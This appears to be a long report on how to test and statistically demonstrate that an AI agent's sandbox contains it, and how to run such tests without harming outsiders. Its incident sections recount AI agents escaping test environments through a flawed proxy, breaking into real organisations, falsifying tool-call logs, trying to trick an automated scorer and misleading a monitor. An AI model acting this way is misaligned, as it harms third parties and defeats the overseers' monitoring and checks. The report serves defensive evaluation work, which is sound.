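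If test runs may not be independent, a long clean record can eventually lower the confidence an assessor can justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The paper calculates the lowest confidence in the second claim that is consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. If the assessor is certain that the runs are independent, every clean run raises this confidence. If the assessor allows some chance that the outcomes are linked, the confidence rises at first and then falls, because a long clean record may mean that the tests are too easy or the failure detector is broken.

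The fall in confidence disappears if the assessor initially gave some probability to the system having no faults. Confidence then levels off below certainty, because clean runs alone can't distinguish a faultless system from a test that always passes. Positive controls can help to tell the two apart, as can marked records that the testers send out on purpose.

### Runs within scenarios within configurations

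Suppose the company runs 300 valid attacks, all unsuccessful. It has ten scenarios and six configurations (three types of node, each with two versions of the network plugin), and it runs every combination five times. The same 300 runs then support three different statements:

| Statement about the chance of a breach per run | Clean runs that count | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario in one configuration | 5 | 45% |
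| One scenario, averaged over the six configurations | 30 | 9.5% |
| The average over all scenarios and configurations | 300 | 1.0% |

A containment claim is about one configuration, so the relevant limit is 45% for each scenario. The company can quote 1.0% only as an average across scenarios, and only if the runs are independent.

Runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. At level 3 of SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5 succeeded in almost every run against three of the weaknesses and in none against the other four. The pooled rate of 40% that Marchand and colleagues report is therefore not close to the rate for any of the seven, and they calculated their interval as if the runs were independent.

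Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If *n* runs fall into groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how closely outcomes within a group agree, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0, every run counts in full, and if it is 1, each group counts as one run. For GPT-5's level-3 results, *ρ* is roughly 0.9, so 35 runs carry about as much information as eight independent ones. Even weak agreement shrinks the effective sample considerably when groups are large. Kaur calculates that with 25 runs per group and a *ρ* of 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one.

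Kaur warns that the formula is an approximation and that testers shouldn't put its result into the exact limit. A statistical model that includes the grouping is better. When no attack succeeds, the outcomes are all the same, so testers can't use them to estimate *ρ*. The company would have to estimate it from runs on its copy of the cluster with planted weaknesses, or assume a cautious value.

Reports also need to state the unit being counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's document on Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, although the model answered each prompt five times. The figures support a harm rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. They don't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, a count closer to what users experience.

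### An attacker who picks the weakest route

Attackers deliberately look for a system's weakest point, whereas surgical complications occur without intent. *Validating Computer Security Methods* (Roque, 2017) discusses the mathematician Norbert Wiener's observation that a physicist need not fear that nature will discover the experimenter's method and change its policy, but an opponent will do so. A breach rate pooled across scenarios describes an attacker who picks scenarios at random, which no competent attacker would do.

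The company's original plan had two attempts on each of ten scenarios. Suppose that one route lets an attack through 20% of the time and the other nine are completely closed. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is

0.8² = 64%

In that case, the pooled upper limit is 14%. This is a correct limit, since the true average is only 2%. But an attacker who identifies the weak route and spends all 20 attempts on it succeeds at least once with probability

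1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

The company should therefore give the result for each scenario before any pooled rate. With two clean attempts per scenario, the limit for each is 78%. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends running an agent several times on each task and reporting the worst case, the variation and the frequency of serious failures as well as the average.

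When no attack succeeds in any of the ten scenarios, the upper limit on breach chance for a single scenario also applies to the weakest one, with no correction for having tested ten. If the weakest scenario has breach chance *p*, the probability that all *n* of its attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that every attack in all ten scenarios fails is at most that.

Adding the limits together would be a mistake in the other direction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures compounds their pessimism. Suppose the company completes 300 independent rounds, each attacking all ten routes once, with no breach. Each route then has a limit of 1%, and adding the ten gives a limit of 10% on the chance of a breach per round. Counting the rounds directly gives a limit of 1%.

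### Routes that nobody tested

These limits on the breach rate apply only to the attacks the testers ran and the attacker they used. GPT-5 did not escape in any of 25 runs at levels 4 and 5 of SandboxEscapeBench, which gives a pooled limit of 11%. Claude Mythos Preview, with 40 times the token budget, escaped in 16 of 25 runs against the same five weaknesses. This result does not invalidate the 11% limit, which covered only GPT-5.

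Trials on tested routes put no bound on the chance that an untested route exists. Kaur shows this with an extreme case in which all the harm comes from situations that are common in real use but that the test almost never covers. The test can then find no harm, however high the real rate of harm is. Amazon's sandboxes came close to this case, since no number of blocked outgoing connections would have revealed their open command server.

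Bayesian methods, which update a stated prior belief in the light of evidence, make the gap explicit. Let *q* be the chance that one independent campaign finds a weakness if the weakness exists. After *n* clean campaigns,

new odds that it exists = old odds × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For an untested route, *q* is zero and the odds that the system is unsafe don't change. For a tested route, a strong campaign in which no attack succeeds can lower those odds far more than the number of tests suggests. In Kaur's illustrative case, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so one clean campaign cuts the odds by a factor of nine. Matching that would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts that each cause harm once in a thousand tries on an unsafe system and half as often on an acceptable one.

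The company could estimate *q* from its planted weaknesses, but an average can mislead. Suppose its experts think there is a 30% chance that a tested route has a weakness, and its attacker finds 40% of planted ones. If the attacker had the same 40% chance of finding every weakness, five clean campaigns would reduce the 30% to about 3%. But if the attacker resembles GPT-5 at level 3, it almost always finds three weaknesses in seven and never finds the other four. Five clean campaigns then reduce the 30% only to about 20%, and further campaigns of the same kind barely help, so the company needs a different attacker to lower it more.

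### Where the prior does the work

The 30% in this example is an expert judgement, and no number of runs on other routes can check it. Experts can base it on the history of similar products, the number of unplanned routes earlier attackers found, and an analysis of what the design makes impossible. The flaws that Babcock and colleagues found in major products and the unplanned escapes in SandboxEscapeBench are both reasons for caution.

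The choice of prior matters more than usual when there are zero events. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new medical imaging dye that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. Priors meant to express ignorance gave limits from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on the known risk of the old dye gave 0.11%.

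They conclude that analysts should state what they know and report the full range of uncertainty, because a number chosen to be cautious can make a real danger look less likely. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit for the false-alarm rate put the probability that she had the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using their own best estimate. Similarly, a company that assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate for its leak detector would be too ready to dismiss an alarm.

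Assessors who can't justify a complete prior can state only the parts they believe. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how to find the worst prediction that fits such partial beliefs. In the simplest case, the assessor states only a probability *θ* that the breach rate is exactly zero. After *n* clean independent runs, the highest chance of at least one breach in the next *n* runs is then

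(1 − √*θ*) / (1 + √*θ*)

The formula no longer includes the number of runs, so the result depends only on *θ*. The table applies different starting assumptions to the same 300 clean runs of one scenario.

| Starting assumption | Chance of a breach in the next 300 runs |
|---|---|
| The breach rate is at the 95% upper limit | 95% |
| All breach rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely | 50% |
| Another common "ignorance" prior, with more weight near 0 and 100% | 29% |
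| 10% belief that the rate is zero, worst case otherwise | 52% |
| 50% belief that the rate is zero, worst case otherwise | 17% |
| 90% belief that the rate is zero, worst case otherwise | 2.6% |

If the company reports the last figure, readers need to know that the assessor was 90% sure before the test began, and why. Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior can be cautious for one question and not for another, so the company can't reuse the same worst case for a different claim.

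### How many runs would be enough?

A company that wants to claim a breach rate below *p* can work out the number of clean runs in advance:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark plan for AI agents that operate networks, calls for a few hundred runs in each combination of conditions to support a claim that agents cause damage in fewer than 1% of runs. It also fixes the analysis before the tests start.

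The table shows Kaur's run counts for three tolerances. The third column assumes that the company's agent makes one hostile attempt a day for the 90 days before the configuration changes. The last column assumes that each test attempt takes eight hours and four run at a time.

| Highest acceptable chance of a breach per run | Clean runs needed | Chance of a breach in 90 attempts at that rate | Time for one scenario |
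|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 60% | 25 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8.6% | 250 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.9% | Almost 7 years |

The counts assume that the runs are independent and that no breach occurs. If a breach occurs and the company repairs the fault, it has a new configuration and must start counting again, as Salako and Zhao describe for nuclear reactor protection systems.

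These numbers are also for only one scenario. To reach even the 1-in-100 level on all ten scenarios within 90 days, the company would need three identical copies of its cluster running attacks continuously. To reach 1 in 10,000, it would need almost 280 copies, and it would get the result on the day the configuration changed.

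## How can live attacks be run without reaching outsiders?

The company with the customer-records agent may have to run a capable attacker for 25 days to test a single route. If the egress rule fails, the test has revealed the flaw, but the attacker is then on the internet with instructions to keep attacking. In 2026, several organisations found that AI models had attacked outsiders during their tests. They were measuring how well the models could attack computers, not testing containment, and most of them believed that the environment was sealed. The incidents show how test environments can fail, but they provide little evidence of how often, because they were discovered in different ways and most of the accounts come from the organisations involved.

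### A permitted service that was vulnerable

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated". The models had no direct route to the internet, but they could install software packages through an internal proxy that fetched them.

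According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, outbound controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the proxy. By Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to either confine the proxy or have good reason to trust it.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for the test's answers ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, 12 days after the agents got out, while investigating an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. There had been earlier signs:

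- **26 May:** Agents used a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access at around this time.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** The agents' activity had crashed the proxy, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the flaws it knew about.
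- **7 July:** Cyber evaluations resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The runs were also less separate than they looked. Many shared one login to the proxy, and agents used the proxy to leave each other notes, including stolen credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the proxy's storage, and used it to regain administrator control. Testers who reuse an environment without clearing it can therefore make the next attack easier. By Kaur's rule, runs that share discoveries like this are not independent trials.

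### A boundary that was never in place

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but the machines were connected because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

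In four of the runs, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target, attacked a real company with the same name and got into a production database. In another, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. In the sixth, a model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded the system was real.

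Anthropic did not find any of the three incidents until 24 July, though the earliest dates from April. The two organisations it had managed to contact by the end of the month had not detected anything. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

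Other Irregular customers were affected too. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been able to reach the internet during tests, and that in one test they had exploited a real site whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests.

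Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each incident had a different scenario. The shared name explains only one of Anthropic's first three incidents. The open connection was the more serious fault and was common to all three.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This doesn't estimate how often a connected model attacks outsiders, because some of those runs may have had no connection. But it does show that waiting for a model to misbehave is a poor way to discover an open connection. At that rate, the chance that 300 runs would pass without an incident is

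(1 − 1/23,500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A script that tried to open one outside connection would have found the fault before the first run.

### Access granted on purpose

AISI's incident was different because its test deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that agents created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. One agent tried to get its code into a real software project, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the maintainer refused it and that AISI found no evidence of harm.

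The only boundary here was the intended scope of the exercise, and the agents did not know its exact limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The activity began on 25 July, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026). AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

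AISI's 10 runs in 122 can't be compared with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because AISI's agents had internet access by design and its count includes failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

Testers can also grant more access than they intend. ComplexDiscovery reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model fetched a test's answers from GitHub because the list of permitted sites was too broad.

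### Which precautions would have helped?

The table gives a judgement, based on the published accounts, of how each precaution would have worked in the three situations.

| Precaution | Open connection at Irregular | Flawed proxy at OpenAI | Deliberate access at AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to connect out before each run | Reveals the fault | Reveals nothing, since the direct route is closed | Confirms what the testers already know |
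| Removing shared services | Doesn't help | Closes the route | Doesn't help |
| Rechecking invented names | Prevents the attack on the company with the same name | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| A separate outer firewall | Blocks the traffic | Blocks it if the proxy is also behind the firewall | Blocks only sites that the test doesn't need |
| Stopping a run when unexpected traffic appears | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Works only if the testers have defined what is unexpected |

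A connection check takes little effort and would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but OpenAI's environment could have passed it. The company needs several of these precautions, and the outer boundary matters most.

### An outer boundary that can hold alone

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. An attacker looks for the easiest way to reach its goal, and breaking the environment may be easier than solving the task. They distinguish inner protections, which are the limits that training places on a model's behaviour, from outer protections, which are built into the environment. They think current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections.

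Anthropic's follow-up experiments support their concern. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the run where it published the malicious package, and made it more obvious that the internet was real. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. They also restarted the model that had stopped on its own, and in most reruns it continued the attack. Testers therefore can't count on the attacker to recognise that it has left the exercise.

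The target of a containment test is a boundary, so the testers need a second boundary around it. The second boundary matters most during the positive controls, when it is the only thing keeping a working attack from reaching the internet.

The company could put a separate copy of its cluster behind a firewall with no route to the internet. Different staff should run the firewall, with credentials that don't exist anywhere inside it. The server meant to receive the marked customer record would be outside the cluster but inside the firewall, so an attack could succeed without reaching outsiders.

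Testers should attack the outer boundary too, because it may have a simpler weakness than the one under test, like the default credentials in SandboxEscapeBench. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox without internet access. Evaluators should instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest setting a budget for the attack, for example treating an environment as effectively secure if an agent can't break it with $10,000 of computing. They acknowledge that this is no guarantee. The result only shows that the boundary held against that budget, so the budget should exceed what the attacker will have in the real test.

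Every service that the attacker can reach through the outer boundary is part of that boundary. Anthropic recommends permitting only one outside connection, to the model, and keeping the access keys outside the environment. The company running the test hosts its model inside the cluster, so it doesn't need even this connection. It can load software packages before the test instead of offering a proxy, and give each run its own credentials. Between runs, it should rebuild the environment rather than clean it.

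### Attackers with an impossible task

Anthropic also advises evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a way outside its scope. OpenAI lists impossible tasks among the causes of its incident.

A containment test can't follow this advice. If the company's inner boundary is sound, every scenario is impossible, and the attacker may use its whole budget looking for another way. The attacker is therefore likely to put the most pressure on the outer boundary when the inner one is working.

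The testers can at least give the attacker an accepted way to end a run. In the January incident that Anthropic found late, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Such an exit also makes it easier for a weak attacker to give up, which testers can see in the record of tokens spent.

### Checks before each run

The connection check should be a script, so that it doesn't depend on what a model happens to try. It should run inside a new pod and try to reach an internet server that the testers own, over each protocol and through each service the pod can use. Every attempt should fail. The script needs its own positive control, run from a machine with internet access. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, so the check has to be automatic.

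The contents of the environment can also limit the harm if something gets out. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of an AI agent at work, many of them with planted attacks. They treat containment as outside the scope of their study and don't rely on their containers to prevent harm. Instead, they use four measures:

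- The credentials are synthetic, so a stolen one doesn't open anything.
- Stolen data goes to addresses from a range reserved for documentation, which don't belong to any real machine on the internet.
- The servers that receive traffic accept connections only from the same machine.
- A program checks the planted code changes before anyone uses them.

This works well when the testers write the attacks and choose where the data goes, but it protects less against an attacker that chooses its own targets. OpenAI's agents found real credentials on the public internet after they got out, so fake credentials inside the sandbox would not have stopped them. The company should still use artificial customer records throughout, since the test checks whether customer records leak.

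Invented names need checking as well. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but it missed this little-known domain. It now wants to repeat the check before each run, because people register new domains all the time. A domain ending in .test or .example is safer, because the internet's naming rules prevent anyone from registering one, though a model may then realise that the target is fictional. Package names need the same care. The malicious package in Anthropic's incident used a previously unregistered name that appeared in the fictional company's instructions.

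The prompt should also be accurate. Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the model has reason to treat everything it reaches as part of the simulation. The company's attacker needs permission to break the egress rule, so its prompt should name the testers' server as the only permitted destination and tell the attacker to stop once the record arrives.

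### Monitoring and the authority to stop

Monitoring has to happen during the run and has to be fast. Anthropic's runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a review afterwards would have come too late for the people affected. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This allows a delay of up to an hour, about as long as the malicious package was available. Anthropic's new monitor for its internal evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

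The model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it. When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the old transcripts, the monitor missed the package incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. Monitoring is also difficult, according to Irregular, because nearly everything a model does in a cyber evaluation looks like an attack, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

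Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by monitoring the outer firewall. No traffic should reach it, so a single packet is reason enough to stop the test, whatever the attacker intended. Testers can also hide random values, which Abdelnabi and colleagues call canaries, in places the attacker should never see. If a canary appears in the attacker's output, the attacker has reached part of the test equipment, and the testers can't trust the result.

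Somebody must then be willing to stop the test. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, but the on-call staff let the run continue. The technology site Diario TI argues that the team trying to measure a model's maximum ability should not be the only one deciding whether the model keeps its access. The company should give that decision to someone who doesn't need the results, and write the rule down in advance. Contact with the outer firewall should halt every run on the same infrastructure. If nobody responds to the alert, the system should halt the runs automatically, which OpenAI is working towards. The runs should not resume until the testers have found the cause and rebuilt the environment.

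### Telling the people affected

Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the first incidents. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what AISI's agents had left behind and to notify the users those agents had contacted. OpenAI reported the flaws in the proxy to its developer, which matters because others use the same software.

Customers of a shared testing service also need to hear about each other's incidents. According to a commentary in the trade publication SC Media, testing contracts usually require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement. The commentary proposes requiring testers to also notify every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, no matter whose test revealed the fault. To do this, the tester needs a dated record of which environment and network policy each run used.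 Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, and such a record could have identified them directly.

Before the test, the company should decide who will contact the owner and hosting provider of any outside system the attacker reaches, and the maker of any software in which the attacker finds a new flaw. It should also have contact details ready, so that whoever discovers a breach doesn't have to look for them first.

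### What is lost by sealing the test

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential to a realistic evaluation, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate the danger. OpenAI's incident supports this. On 19 July, agents found that the machine they were running on had a recently published kernel flaw, retrieved existing attack code, adapted it and took control of the machine. An attacker without internet access would have had to write that code from scratch.

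But realism also adds risk, because the more convincing a simulated company is, the harder it is for a model to notice that it has reached a real one. Diario TI recommends granting access in stages, starting with simulated networks and then adding approved destinations. Outside systems would come last and only in exceptional cases, with human approval for any action that changes something. Anthropic decides case by case, based on whether it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

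The conflict is less severe for a containment claim than for a measurement of how well a model can attack. The company wants to know whether data can cross its boundary, and testers can find this out as well with a server behind the outer firewall as with a stranger's server. To make up for the lack of internet access, they can give the attacker a recent offline copy of public vulnerability reports and attack code, updated before each campaign.

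A sealed copy leaves out the company's real connection to the outside, including the lookup servers and other services that the company does not control. To cover part of this gap, the testers can let the AI attacker search freely in the sealed copy and have a person review the actions that succeeded or came close. The testers then turn these actions into fixed scripts and run them on the live cluster, using an artificial record and a destination that they own. The scripts will not go on to attack outsiders, but this method could miss a weakness that exists only in the live connection.

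## Who should check the result, and what must they be given?

The company with the customer-records agent built the boundary, chose the routes, ran the attacks and scored the results. Even if it did all this honestly, readers have only its word for that, and people who missed a route when designing the boundary will probably miss it when testing too. An outside check would help, but how much depends on which part of the work the outsider does.

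### Four jobs that an outsider can do

Somebody has to design the attacks, run them, judge the outcome and decide what to publish. An outsider can do any of these jobs while the company keeps the others.

| Arrangement | Designs the attacks | Runs the attacks | Judges the outcome | Decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Hired attack team | Team, within the company's scope | Team | Team and company | Company |
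| Public competition | Participants | Participants | Organiser | Organiser |
| Company's attacks, outside scorer | Company | Company | Outsider | Depends on the contract |

If the company designs the attacks, an honest outside team may run them all without testing the route that matters. AEGIS, a monitoring system, detected all four attacks on its builders' own list, and it would have scored just as well if outsiders had run them. A company that runs the attacks itself may also not try as hard as someone who wants them to succeed.

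The judge matters most in borderline cases. Commey's full containment system let through either 3% or about 20% of attacks, depending on how the judge counts those held for a human reviewer.

Control over publication can undo the other three kinds of independence. Suppose a boundary has a weakness that a competent outside team finds half the time. If the company hires five teams and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that it has at least one clean report to publish is

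1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Even if each team does excellent work, the company should announce each test before it starts, so that readers can ask about any report that is never published.

### Repeating the analysis, the test or the attack

People use "replicated" for three different checks, so this report gives each its own name. Reproduction means repeating the analysis from the released records and code. Replication means running the same attacks on another cluster. A fresh attack means giving a new team the claim and letting it choose its own methods.

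| Error in the original test | Reproduction | Replication | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miscounted or wrongly scored run | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| A result that depends on an unrecorded setting | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| An attack that never worked | If the records include positive controls | Yes, if the new test has positive controls | No |
| A missing route | No | No | Yes |
| An attacker who was too weak | Only if the records show it | No, with the same attacker | Yes |

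Reproduction takes the least work of any check, and it can change a result. Singh and Srinivasa went back to the saved requests and found three leaks that their detector had missed. But reproduction can't reveal anything that the original equipment did not record.

A replication needs more careful interpretation. If an attack fails on the company's cluster but succeeds on a second one, the company's claim may still be true, because it covers only one configuration. But some difference between the clusters must have let the attack succeed, and until somebody finds that difference, nobody knows whether the next software update will introduce it on the company's cluster.

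Only a fresh attack tests the company's idea of what an attacker might do. An attack by a new team is also an independent trial in Kaur's sense, if the team starts without the first team's findings. If the new team fails too, the company can show it the earlier results and let it continue. This makes the attacker stronger but doesn't add another independent trial.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

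After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This was an incident investigation, not a containment test, but it shows how much what outsiders can find depends on the terms of their access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how far the compromise extended, whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate, or whether its safeguards worked, which is the first thing anyone testing a containment claim would want to ask.

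The researchers' picture changed as OpenAI gave them more records:

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Share of relevant activity covered | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Main types of message identified; sophistication of the coordination unclear |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | Most of the chronology reconstructed; falsified records discovered |

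OpenAI had selected the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it used a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board, where the agents left each other notes.

The researchers checked whether this set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. In the final set, they traced 93 messages to the exact action and six more to a likely author. The company's checker could do the same with any two records produced by different equipment. For example, the checker could pick random connections from the node's network log and look for the test run that opened each one.

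The fuller records let METR discover that agents had falsified some of their tool calls, the entries that record a command and its output. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases.

The researchers could not question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible, or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they acknowledge that they might have missed deliberate deception.

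### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims, so the differences between the two reports are unreconciled.

The reports emphasize different reasons for the agents' attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents could already generate an answer for any task and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

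METR's evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, but they suggest mixed motives, with the scorer probably the main one. This matters for test design because taking the answers off the internet would do little to stop an agent whose main target is the scorer.

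The reports also describe the tampering differently. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do. A company that claims tampering did not affect such logs should let the checker compare them with the transcripts.

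OpenAI did not have to accept METR's conclusions, and it could redact any non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. At the start of its report, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether the deleted material was important.

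METR also admits that it did not want a harsh report to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it shows that refusing a fee does not make an evaluator fully independent.

### What older testing schemes offer

Other industries have divided these jobs for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards, the developer pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate, so the laboratory paid by the developer does not make the final decision.

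The laboratory's vulnerability analysis proceeds in stages. Evaluators search public sources for weaknesses in similar products, then study the design documents and, at the higher levels, the source code. They attack the weaknesses that look exploitable and rate the difficulty of each attack:

attack potential = time + expertise + inside knowledge + opportunity + equipment

Each factor has a points scale. In version 3.1 of the evaluation method, an attack that scores 0–9 needs only a "basic" attacker. The higher bands are 10–13, 14–19, 20–24, and 25 and above. A product fails at every level if it has a weakness that an attack scoring 0–9 can exploit.

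AI agents upset these ratings. Consider an invented weakness in the company's cluster that a human expert could exploit after three weeks of work, and suppose that a layman with an AI agent could do the same in an afternoon:

| Factor | Expert working alone | Layman with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
| Restricted documents needed | 3 | 3 |
| Access to the target | 0 | 0 |
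| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 3 |

The cluster no longer withstands even a basic attacker, so a certificate could go out of date when a new model appears, even if the product hasn't changed. The scale also doesn't account for tokens or parallel attempts, so an evaluator of AI agents would have to report those separately.

Threat-led testing is closer to a live attack on a cluster. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for testing financial firms, gives separate roles to those who study likely attackers and those who carry out the attack. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test while it runs. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders replay it together. The authority then attests that the test followed the required procedure, but not that the firm is secure.

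The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act allows some firms to use their own testers, but they must hire outside testers for at least every third test, and their threat intelligence must always come from an outside provider. Large banks must always use outside testers. A company testing an AI agent could similarly have its own staff run the routine attacks between outside tests, as long as somebody outside the company chooses the threats.

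SP 800-115, a guide from the American standards agency NIST, takes a more procedural approach. A penetration test moves through planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and returns to discovery whenever an attack gains new access. Before the test starts, the parties sign rules of engagement that define what the testers may touch. This procedure works well for AI containment tests, except that an AI attacker can repeat discovery and attack too quickly for a person to approve each step. Firewall settings and automatic stops must therefore also enforce the rules.

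### What AI developers have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. These "embedded" evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch a model in training and question the people who build it.

Anthropic has gone further so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that by 15 October the company had started giving a METR team this access, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

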